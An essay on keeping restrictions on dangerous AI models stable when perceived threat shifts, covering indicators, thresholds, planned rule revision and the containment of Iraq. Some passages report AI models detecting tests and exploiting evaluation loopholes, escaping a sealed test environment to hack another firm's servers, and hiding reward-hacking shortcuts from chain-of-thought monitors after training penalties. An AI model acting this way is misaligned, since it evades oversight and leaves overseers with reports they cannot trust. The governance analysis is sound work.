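# Keeping the containment of a dangerous AI system stable when the perceived threat changes

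## What a containment arrangement is and how a change in perceived threat can undo it

A containment arrangement is a set of restrictions that one or more parties maintain on a dangerous system, such as limits on who can access it, how it is used, where it runs or how far anyone may develop it. Laboratories maintain such arrangements for lethal viruses, and states maintain them for nuclear weapons. In 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models began to maintain them too. The word "containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George F. Kennan argued for using hard power and economic and cultural pressure to hold the Soviet Union within its borders. In *Containment for AI*, Mustafa Suleyman (2024) uses the word for the laws, technical safeguards and company practices that would keep AI under human control, rather than for Kennan's doctrine or a sealed box.

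Arrangements like these can fail even when the system they restrain hasn't changed. Legislators might tighten the restrictions because an accident frightened them, or let them lapse after three uneventful years because people decided the worry was overdone. In both cases, the reasons have little to do with how much harm the system could do. The practical problem is to build an arrangement that changes in response to new evidence but not in response to alarm or pressure.

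### Forms it takes for AI

The simplest containment arrangement is to release a system only to vetted users. In April 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. On September 30 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers similar early access to defenders, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

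A government can also make release depend on its approval. This happened in the United States without a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary vetting of new models for up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any mandatory licence. Yet by June 26, two weeks after export controls had forced two Anthropic models offline, OpenAI was offering its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as voluntary in name only. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner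 (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

A company can bind itself through its own safety framework, a document that describes how it will manage risks as its models grow more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's scaling policy is a well-known example. How much a framework constrains a company depends on who interprets it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites the allegation that OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "high" risk for cybersecurity and then released it without some of the safeguards that, on the critics' reading, the rating required. In September 2026, leading companies also jointly committed at the White House to internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an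 independent board committee. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the commitment's flexibility but finds that it does not specify when the government may step in or what tools it may use.

The most ambitious form has been proposed but not adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

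These forms differ in how many parties have to keep to them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that depends on several. A company that is ahead can slow down by itself and use the time to work on safety, but only until its lead runs out. Restraint among several parties can last longer, but any one of them can undo it.

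### The held model

In an invented example, an AI company owns a model that broke into replicas of hospital and power networks during tests. The owner therefore lets only 100 vetted organisations use the held model, most of which defend such networks. A national regulator has agreed to the restriction and must consent before the owner loosens it. A rival developer, about six months behind the owner, has made no commitments.

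The six-month figure is realistic. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, while Americans for Responsible Innovation thought weeks or months more likely. Scher and colleagues consider a different gap and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone.

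### Danger, threat assessment and perceived threat

The danger is how likely and how serious harm from the system really is. It depends on what the model can do, who can reach it, and how well the potential victims have defended themselves. The threat assessment is a written judgement of that danger, with its evidence. The perceived threat is how dangerous the system seems to decision makers and the public. People tend to call all three "the threat", which causes much confusion in arguments about restrictions.

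Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the hospitals among the held model's users spend the spring repairing the flaws it has found. The danger falls, but the regulator still has January's assessment on file and no newspaper has reported the repairs. Now suppose that evaluators rerun the January tests, giving the model ten times as long for each attempt, and it succeeds where it had failed. The assessment must change, although the model and the hospitals are the same as the day before and the public has heard nothing. Finally, suppose that a botched software update shuts down a chain of clinics and commentators blame AI. The held model had no part in it, and evaluators have learned nothing new about the model, but ministers demand that the owner cut off all 100 users by Friday.

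In real cases, assessment and perception are harder to separate, because an assessment shapes perception as soon as someone announces it. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "spiked the cortisol level" with talk of a cyber weapon, though Sacks granted that there was some truth in it. Two parties can also assess the same model differently. When the government asked for the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but conceded that unforeseen risks might appear once users combined it with other tools.

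Nobody observes the danger directly, so ministers who say that public fear exceeds the danger can only mean that it exceeds the assessed danger, and the assessment may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. An arrangement therefore has to rely on its assessment, because nothing better is available, while allowing for the assessment being out of date or mistaken. A jump in public alarm is a poor reason to change a restriction, but it can be a good reason to look at the evidence again.

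### The changes an arrangement has to survive

A sudden shock changes the perceived threat within hours, but a proper reassessment takes weeks, and pressure to do something visible is greatest during those weeks. Some shocks carry real information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers. The news was frightening, but it was also evidence about what such models do. The people running a containment arrangement have to use such evidence without letting fear decide how they respond.

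Long periods without an incident gradually lower the perceived threat. But a quiet year is weak evidence that a contained system is harmless, because working restrictions would probably have kept the year quiet even if the system were dangerous. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a contained model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance of a quiet year under containment is 95 percent; if it is harmless, a quiet year is certain. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, a quiet year should lower the regulator's estimate from 50 percent to just under 49 percent. If the model had been open to everybody, and a dangerous model had only a 40 percent chance of a quiet year, the estimate should have fallen to about 29 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two results explains why people so easily read too much into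 a quiet period that restrictions produced.

Sometimes the evidence does show that the danger is smaller, and then an arrangement that cannot loosen is also at risk of failing, because its parties have a legitimate grievance. Better safeguards can reduce the danger even when the model remains as capable. In early June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it was offering one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5.2 was for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2 was for wider use, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. How much danger remains in Fable 5.2 depends on how well those safeguards hold, so the assessment has to cover them as well as the model.

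When a rival advances, restricting a model achieves less, even though the model itself hasn't changed. If the rival publicly releases an equally capable model, an attacker no longer needs the restricted one. Beliefs about the rival matter even before such a release. Carlsmith considers two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI. Each expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it gets there first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that believes its competitor is rushing does better to rush too, but if it believes the competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Mutual restraint and racing are both stable once established, but a change of belief can move the countries from restraint to a race. Carlsmith concedes that the argument fails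 for a competitor that thinks the risk isn't real and will rush whatever the others do.

A change of government replaces the people who read the assessment. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order and its later rule limiting the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, both used the computing power used in training as a proxy for what a model could do, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration repealed the order, though the models had not become safer. It then moved a good way back toward oversight, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Markets can undo an arrangement in a similar way. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518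 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. It argues that such spending commitments, together with public shareholders, give a company a powerful incentive not to pause. The writer is campaigning against the share offering, but the point about incentives does not depend on that.

### Two opposite errors

Parties who loosen a restriction too early risk a miss, which is a failure to act on a danger that is present. Parties who keep or tighten a restriction without cause make the opposite error, a false alarm, by acting on a danger that is absent. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

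It is hard to say which error is more common. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies on how governments handled early warnings of environmental and health hazards, and most of the cases are misses. But the agency acknowledged that its first volume left a gap on false alarms, so the count reflects which cases were chosen as much as how governments behave. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines the common claim that precaution leads to many needless regulations.

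Misses are also easier to discover than false alarms, because they leave victims and usually lead to an inquiry. After a false alarm, a useful model goes unused and software flaws go unrepaired, and the restriction prevents the wide use that might have shown the model to be harmless. The harm can still be large. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme then covered about 200.

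Let *p* be the probability that the held model is dangerous, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss is *pM* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*F* from holding it, so holding is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/21, a little under 5 percent. Suppose the rival then releases an equally capable model, and half of the harm that holding would have prevented will now happen anyway. *M* drops to 10 times *F* and the threshold rises to 1/11, about 9 percent. An owner and a regulator who put *p* at 7 percent were right to hold the model before the rival's release and would be right to loosen containment after it, although the model is as dangerous as before. No one can measure these quantities so precisely, but the formula helps identify what a disagreement is about. New test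 results affect the estimate of *p*, a rival's release affects *M*, and a new government often judges both *M* and *F* differently.

A stable arrangement can change its restrictions, but only for reasons, and by a procedure, that the parties agreed on beforehand. Leaving a rule alone can loosen it. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable each year, so a cap fixed at that number would permit more and more capability. They therefore provide for revising the cap. The June export controls were the opposite of such a planned revision. The security expert Alex Stamos saw no factual basis for them, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls them "arbitrary, post-hoc". Parties cannot list every good reason in advance, but they can agree on who will decide when something unforeseen happens, what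 evidence the decision will rest on, and which rules will apply in the meantime.

### The order of the work

The owner and the regulator of the held model start by writing down the threat assessment, since every later step refers to it. They then agree on indicators, which are measurements relevant to the danger that they will watch, such as the share of replica networks the model can break into unaided. For each indicator they set a threshold, the value at which a consequence agreed in advance must follow. A trigger is the rule that links a threshold, a date or an event to its consequence, which may be an automatic measure or a review. Reviews need dates, decision makers and a default, meaning what happens if the parties meet and cannot agree.

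Other terms govern how the parties loosen restrictions or leave the arrangement. A relaxation condition is one the parties must meet before they loosen a restriction, and an expiry date ends a measure unless they actively renew it. An exception clause lets a party suspend a duty for a time and stay in the arrangement by accepting a penalty. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave altogether, usually after giving notice. The parties then have to test these terms against a breakout, in which one party rushes, secretly or openly, to gain the capability that the arrangement restrains. They must ask whether the response window, the time the others have to respond before the breakout succeeds, is long enough.

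After that, the owner and the regulator must keep the arrangement working through a sudden shock, competitive and political pressure, and quiet years in which inspectors retire and budgets shrink. The last task is to judge how much of this the evidence supports, drawing on the AI cases of 2025 and 2026 and the longer record of arms control, biosafety, nuclear power and environmental treaties.

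## Writing down the threat assessment the arrangement rests on

The owner and the regulator of the contained model both think it is dangerous enough to restrict, but possibly for different reasons. Suppose the owner is worried because the model broke into replica hospital networks in tests, while the regulator is worried about one criminal gang that has been attacking real ones. Nobody notices the difference until the police arrest the gang. The regulator is then ready to loosen the restriction, but the owner sees no new evidence about the model, and each suspects the other of giving in to pressure.

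A written threat assessment brings out such differences at the start and guards against forgetting. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a web summary by the American research institute RAND of its book by James Dewar, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar describes how the assumptions behind a successful plan become part of an organisation's routines and can become unchallengeable because everyone accepts them. An arrangement that runs for years will outlast most of the officials who set it up. Their successors may keep a restriction after the reason for it has gone, or drop it because they never learned the reason.

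### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed the method for the US Army, which wanted to know how it might have to fight up to 30 years ahead. The Soviet bloc was falling apart at the time, so extrapolating from trends to one likely future no longer made sense. In the original report, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start instead with an existing plan and identify the assumptions behind it.

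They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change those plans significantly were it false. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "important". The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but it could have fought alone without changing its plan significantly. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and its plan would have needed significant changes if they were not, so only the assumption about weapons was important. Dewar's later book calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

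To find the assumptions behind the Army's documents, the RAND team read them and interviewed the drafters. The team agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents had left unstated, including one about the effectiveness of long-range weapons. The team advises looking for real choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each choice to be right. For the held model, the parties might ask why the owner admits 100 organisations rather than ten or ten thousand.

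The next step is to find which important assumptions could fail during the period the plan covers. Planners have to consider what could happen, not just what they expect. The RAND team asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years, to get them to think beyond the day's news. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing the Army's role in it. The questions showed which changes they thought possible. One question was whether the United Nations now had enough military force to enforce sanctions.

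For each vulnerable assumption, planners then name a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption's vulnerability is changing. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Signposts for technology are fairly easy to find, because an army has to demonstrate a new weapon before fielding it. Political signposts are harder to find, and someone has to judge how much a series of events shows. Dewar and colleagues considered a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that even seven UN interventions in a row would not settle whether that world had arrived. Where a signpost can be measured, the parties can later make it an indicator with a numerical threshold.

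The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action tries to control whether an assumption fails, usually by protecting it, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it does fail. Dewar's example is a dinner date on Friday that depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is a hedging action. Hedging actions are harder to think of because planners must imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

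No one can take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test for which ones to start now. An action can wait if a signpost would give enough warning to complete it, or if it could still be completed in time after the assumption had failed. Otherwise it should start now. Suppose the owner's rival could release a model equivalent to the held one without notice, and hospitals need four months to repair the flaws that such a model would exploit. The owner and the regulator should get the repairs started now, even though the rival may never release anything.

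There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's own success stories are modest. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom, but the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. He also grants that planners cannot identify every way a plan could fail. His partial remedy is to show the list to outsiders, who often add something obvious that the insiders missed. For a containment arrangement, the method is useful mostly because it produces a list that the parties can check against later events.

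### The held model's assessment

The owner and the regulator might record the following, with the evidence, the date and any dissent attached to each entry.

| Entry | What the parties write down | Sign that it is changing | Action to protect it or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into poorly maintained networks but not well-defended ones | It breaks into a well-defended replica when evaluators give it more time | Protect: bar users from connecting it to attack tools |
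| Likely misusers | Criminal gangs want the model, but none can reach it through the 100 users | A user's login details appear for sale | Hedge: be able to cut off one user within the hour |
| Strength of safeguards | Filters stop users from attacking networks they do not own | Outside testers get past the filters | Protect: pay testers to look for gaps |
| Scale of harm | A successful attack would close a region's hospitals for days, not weeks | A real outage lasts longer than that | Hedge: have hospitals rehearse working on paper |
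| Rivals' position | The rival needs about six months to catch up | The rival starts recruiting customers for a similar model | Hedge: repair hospital networks now |
| Accepted risk | A miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm | None, because this is a decision | Named officials may change it, in writing and with reasons |

New evidence can show that any of the first five entries is wrong. The ratio of 20 between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm reflects how much the parties mind each error, so no test could show that it should be 15 instead. Under the expected-loss formula, a ratio of 20 means holding the model when the chance of danger is above about 5 percent.

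The separation isn't perfect, because facts can move that line too. A rival's release raises it, and evidence that outages last for weeks would lower it, even though the parties mind a given harm as much as before. With separate entries, the parties can at least see which of these has happened.

### Rules that plan for their own revision

A written assessment helps only if somebody later compares it with new evidence, and regulators seldom do. Every American administration from Carter's to Clinton's told agencies to review their existing rules, with little effect. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes that had done better.

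They assembled 32 federal initiatives that supposedly involved revising existing rules, most of them in environmental, health and safety regulation. They first dropped more than half, either because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it changed only minor requirements. Those dropped included six policies that promised a review every two, three or five years. To count as "planned adaptation", a programme then needed both a prior commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts to inform that review. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything. The highway safety agency had produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its own staff did not know of anyone who had used them.

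The five remaining programmes covered air pollutants, transport safety (chiefly aviation), medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. The agency has often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others. They also changed which airborne particles the agency measured. It began with visible smoke, moved to particles under 10 micrometres when studies linked smaller particles to illness, and later moved to those under 2.5.

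Aviation reviews safety after accidents rather than on a fixed cycle. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident, then sends recommendations to the regulator that certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

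All five programmes keep the people who reassess the evidence apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that where planned adaptation exists, someone outside the agency imposed it. They suggest that agencies resist it because companies may not take a rule seriously if it might soon change, officials fear looking weak if they reverse themselves, and reviewing old rules uses money that an agency wants for new ones. But when everyone treats a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research on the question it settled.

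The survey was small and informal, and its evidence that planned adaptation leads to better rules is thin. McCray and colleagues describe the medicines programme as a weak version of planned adaptation. The nutrition reviews lost their regular schedule when their core funding ended. The idea has nonetheless spread. The 2016 conference recorded in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) included sessions on self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. McCray and colleagues also point to similar provisions in international agreements, including UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons.

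### The containment of Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The containment of Iraq ended when the perceived threat changed, and the record of it is unusually full because a British public inquiry opened the government's papers and American investigators searched the country after the war. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, containment after the 1991 Gulf War had four main parts: a ban on possessing or developing weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, an arms embargo, economic sanctions, and no-fly zones over the north and south, patrolled by American and British forces in the region.

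In *Containing Iraq*, Lopez and Cortright (2004) credit UN inspectors with dismantling almost all of Iraq's prohibited weapons between 1991 and 1998. The inspectors disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent, accounted for all but two of 819 banned Scud missiles and demolished the main biological weapons plant. From 1994 they also had monitoring equipment in the country. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them but gave way at important moments because it wanted the sanctions lifted. Its military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s.

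In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq just before an American-led bombing campaign, and outside governments lost their independent view of Iraq's weapons. A year later the Security Council created a new inspectorate and offered to suspend economic sanctions in return for cooperation, but Iraq refused to let the inspectors in. By then Iraq was evading some of the sanctions. In February 2001 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, estimated that Saddam Hussein would divert between $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion that year through smuggling and abuse of the oil-for-food programme, which allowed Iraq to sell oil to buy civilian goods. According to the Iraq Inquiry's conclusions, the committee also saw broad international agreement on keeping the arms embargo, and the British government's stated position was that containment had broadly succeeded.

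In November 2001, the committee judged that Iraq had played no role in the attacks of 11 September and that practical cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda was unlikely. It saw no credible evidence that Iraq had covertly passed weapons technology to terrorists. In March 2002 Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair: "Objectively, the threat from Iraq has not worsened as a result of 11 September." Straw added that the tolerance of the international community, and especially of the United States, had changed. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that Straw's assessment was absolutely accurate. He said Saddam had not done more, but "our perception of the risk had shifted". He also said the attackers would have killed 30,000 people instead of 3,000 if they could have.

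In public, though, Blair and Straw argued from late February 2002 that Iraq was a threat that had to be dealt with. That September, Blair described Iraq's weapons to Parliament with more certainty than the intelligence justified, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Report executive summary*. Inspectors returned in November and carried out 237 missions over four months without finding a revived nuclear, chemical or biological programme. They did find a missile that flew 30 kilometres beyond the permitted 150, and Iraq had begun destroying its stock of these missiles when the invasion started in March 2003.

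The US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence commissioned the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004 (Duelfer, *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*). Its key findings, which open with a chapter called *Regime Strategic Intent*, largely confirm the inspectors' conclusions. Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the group found no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year and apparently made no more. It abandoned its biological programme in late 1995. The group could not document that every biological agent was gone, and many of its witnesses were prisoners with reasons to lie. Missile work did grow after the inspectors left, and engineers drew up designs with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres.

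Lopez and Cortright conclude that containment worked and could have continued indefinitely. In May 2002 the Security Council had agreed on "smart" sanctions, which freed civilian trade but kept the arms embargo, removing the main humanitarian objection. The analyst Kenneth Pollack, whom they quote, thought containment "would not have lasted much longer" and that Saddam would eventually have rebuilt his programmes. Blair told the inquiry that Russia had accepted the new sanctions only after their sponsors dropped tighter controls at Iraq's borders, where the old sanctions had leaked.

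The Survey Group's findings give Pollack and Blair some support, even though Iraq's arsenals were empty. Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and by the end of 1999 they had nearly ended in practice. Iraq took in more than $11 billion in illicit revenue over the whole sanctions period, and by 2003 it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Lopez and Cortright reply that Iraq spent most of its smuggling money on the army, the security services, palaces and bribes, leaving almost nothing for banned weapons. In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, however, Cortright and Lopez (1999) had argued that the economic sanctions had achieved their aims and were now doing far more harm than good.

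The evidence that containment had kept the weapons programmes down is strong, but the invasion made it impossible to test whether containment would have continued to do so. The 2002 agreement is some evidence that it would have, but inspectors got back in under a threat of invasion that Washington could hardly have kept up for years. In RAND's terms, "the sanctions will hold" was a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption. Lopez and Cortright suggest actions that could have protected it, such as installing detection equipment at border crossings and closing the pipeline through Syria.

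### Accepted risk as a separate entry

If the British government had kept a record like the held model's, September 2001 would have changed some entries but not others. The entry for Iraq's capability would have stayed the same, with a note that nobody had inspected since 1998. The entry for likely misusers would have needed revision, because the attacks were evidence of how many people terrorists were willing to kill. In his 2016 response to the inquiry's report, on the Tony Blair Institute's website, Blair said he had feared that such groups might get weapons from a rogue regime by accident or design. This was a claim about likelihood, and the intelligence committee had already looked for credible evidence of it in Iraq's case and found none. The largest change was in how much risk the government would accept. Governments are entitled to decide to tolerate less risk, but voters and allies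 can judge that decision only if they know the government has made it.

Mixing the two also damages the assessment. Lopez and Cortright describe how American officials, without inspectors on the ground, fell back on worst-case assumptions. A worst-case assumption mostly reflects how little risk the estimator will accept, even though it looks like an estimate, and it is hard to correct with evidence. In the 1990s, officials in Washington took each new weapons find as proof of bad faith and suspected that more weapons were hidden, although each find also reduced the number left.

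Suppose the botched software update has shut down the clinics and ministers want action against the held model. They may decide that a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 20, which lowers the chance of danger that justifies holding a model to about 1 percent. They sign that entry and give their reasons, and the evaluators leave their own entries unchanged. A calmer government can go back to 20 the following year without anyone having to show that the model has become safer. But if the ministers had pressed the evaluators to raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 7 percent to 30, the owner would have to disprove a figure that didn't come from any test.

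## Choosing indicators and setting thresholds

The held model's assessment lists signs that its entries may be going out of date, but most of them are too vague to act on. One sign is that the model breaks into a well-defended replica network when evaluators give it more time. The parties haven't agreed how much more time to give, how many replicas to try, or what the owner must do on the day of a break-in. If they wait until after a break-in to decide, the owner will be thinking about its customers and the regulator about its minister. It would be better for them to turn the sign into an indicator now, with a threshold and a trigger, while neither knows whom the answers will favor.

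### If-then commitments

AI developers usually write such rules as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example of such a capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has it, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting that help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do this should not keep the model.

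People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can sign the same commitment. Those who think the danger is close expect the commitment to require strong protections soon, while those who think it is remote expect to do little more than some testing.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has the capability. Ideally, evaluators would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Evaluators could instead set the novices equally difficult tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote the primer, most evaluators were asking models questions about chemistry and biology, a much easier test than the real task. A model that cannot answer those questions is unlikely to make a good coach, but a model that can answer them may still lack the capability.

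Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests for a dangerous capability, those tests can no longer show that a model lacks it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. If a model does well even on those, no practical test remains that could rule the capability out, and the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. The primer also recommends a buffer, so that protections take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near.

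A common objection is that developers will reinterpret a threshold once they reach it. Karnofsky points out that phrases in OpenAI's framework, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave a lot of room for interpretation. This ambiguity becomes important only when models get close to the threshold. In its safety report, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of the company's thresholds, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own.

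Some critics would answer this with retroactive if-then commitments, meaning commitments a careful person might have written in 2020. They suggest one that called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deception or feigned agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the critics conclude that companies should stop development until safety researchers agree on protections and the companies have put them in place. They care little whether a model strictly met each condition, because they think the time to stop is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

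This fairly describes how standards slip, but it is weaker as proof that anyone broke a promise, because its supporters chose the 2020 conditions after seeing which ones had come true. It also makes any restart depend on researchers agreeing, with no default if they never do. The owner and the regulator of the held model can avoid both problems by dating their commitment and describing the test that settles it. They can also agree that new wording applies only from the next test onward, so that neither can rewrite a threshold to excuse a result it already has.

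### What a good indicator has to do

An indicator should rise and fall with the danger, be hard to game, be available in time to act on, and be something every party can check. Few measurements do well on all four criteria.

In 2009 the World Health Organization used an indicator that was timely but did not track harm. Its revised scale of six influenza phases, published that April, measured how far a new virus had spread among people. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region and at least one country of another. A new H1N1 virus met these criteria within weeks. On 11 June the organisation declared phase 6, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, and most patients were recovering quickly, often without treatment. But the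 phases did not measure severity, and several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6.

An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported on the response in 2011. It found no evidence for the claim by some European critics that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It criticised the WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity and called the phase structure needlessly complex. In the WHO's defence, case reports show spread within days, but nobody can estimate severity well until they know how many mild cases doctors never saw. The committee recommended simpler phases and separate measures of severity. In 2013 the WHO cut the phases to four and told governments to act on their own risk assessments.

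The Bank of England once based a threshold on unemployment, which had tracked overheating in the economy but then stopped doing so. In August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8 percent, the Bank said it would not raise interest rates at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent, unless inflation or financial stability became a problem first. Its forecasters expected that to take until 2016 or later. By January 2014 the published rate was 7.1 percent. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgement of the economy's spare capacity, and the rate published in April was 6.9 percent. Firms had hired many more workers than expected, but output per worker stayed weak and inflation was falling, so low unemployment was a poor sign that the economy was overheating. The Bank did not raise rates until November 2017.

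The Bank of England was right, in economic terms, to drop its 7 percent unemployment threshold, because a rate rise in spring 2014 would have addressed an inflation problem that Britain did not have. The Bank had also said from the start that reaching 7 percent would lead it to reconsider policy, not automatically raise rates. A sceptic could still call this a perfect case of an institution dropping its threshold just before reaching it. The Bank had not openly made the threshold depend on the assumption that lower unemployment would put more pressure on prices. If parties write down why an indicator should track the danger, they can later show that it no longer does, and a change then looks less like an excuse.

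Gaming can make an indicator unreliable even when nobody intends it. AI developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to catch reward hacking, which means getting a high grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent during the run. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good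 evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

If the 26 percent rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, and about 80 of the later 126. Anyone counting only the shortcuts it admitted would have reported a 10 percent drop, even though the total had risen by about a quarter. So if the regulator watches the held model's written reasoning, the owner must not train the model against that reasoning.

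Checking an indicator depends mostly on who holds the data. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power between serving customers, improving capabilities and other research, and want an independent auditor to verify the figures. An auditor can count computer time, but someone still has to define "improving capabilities". In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in largely the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

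### What one positive test is worth

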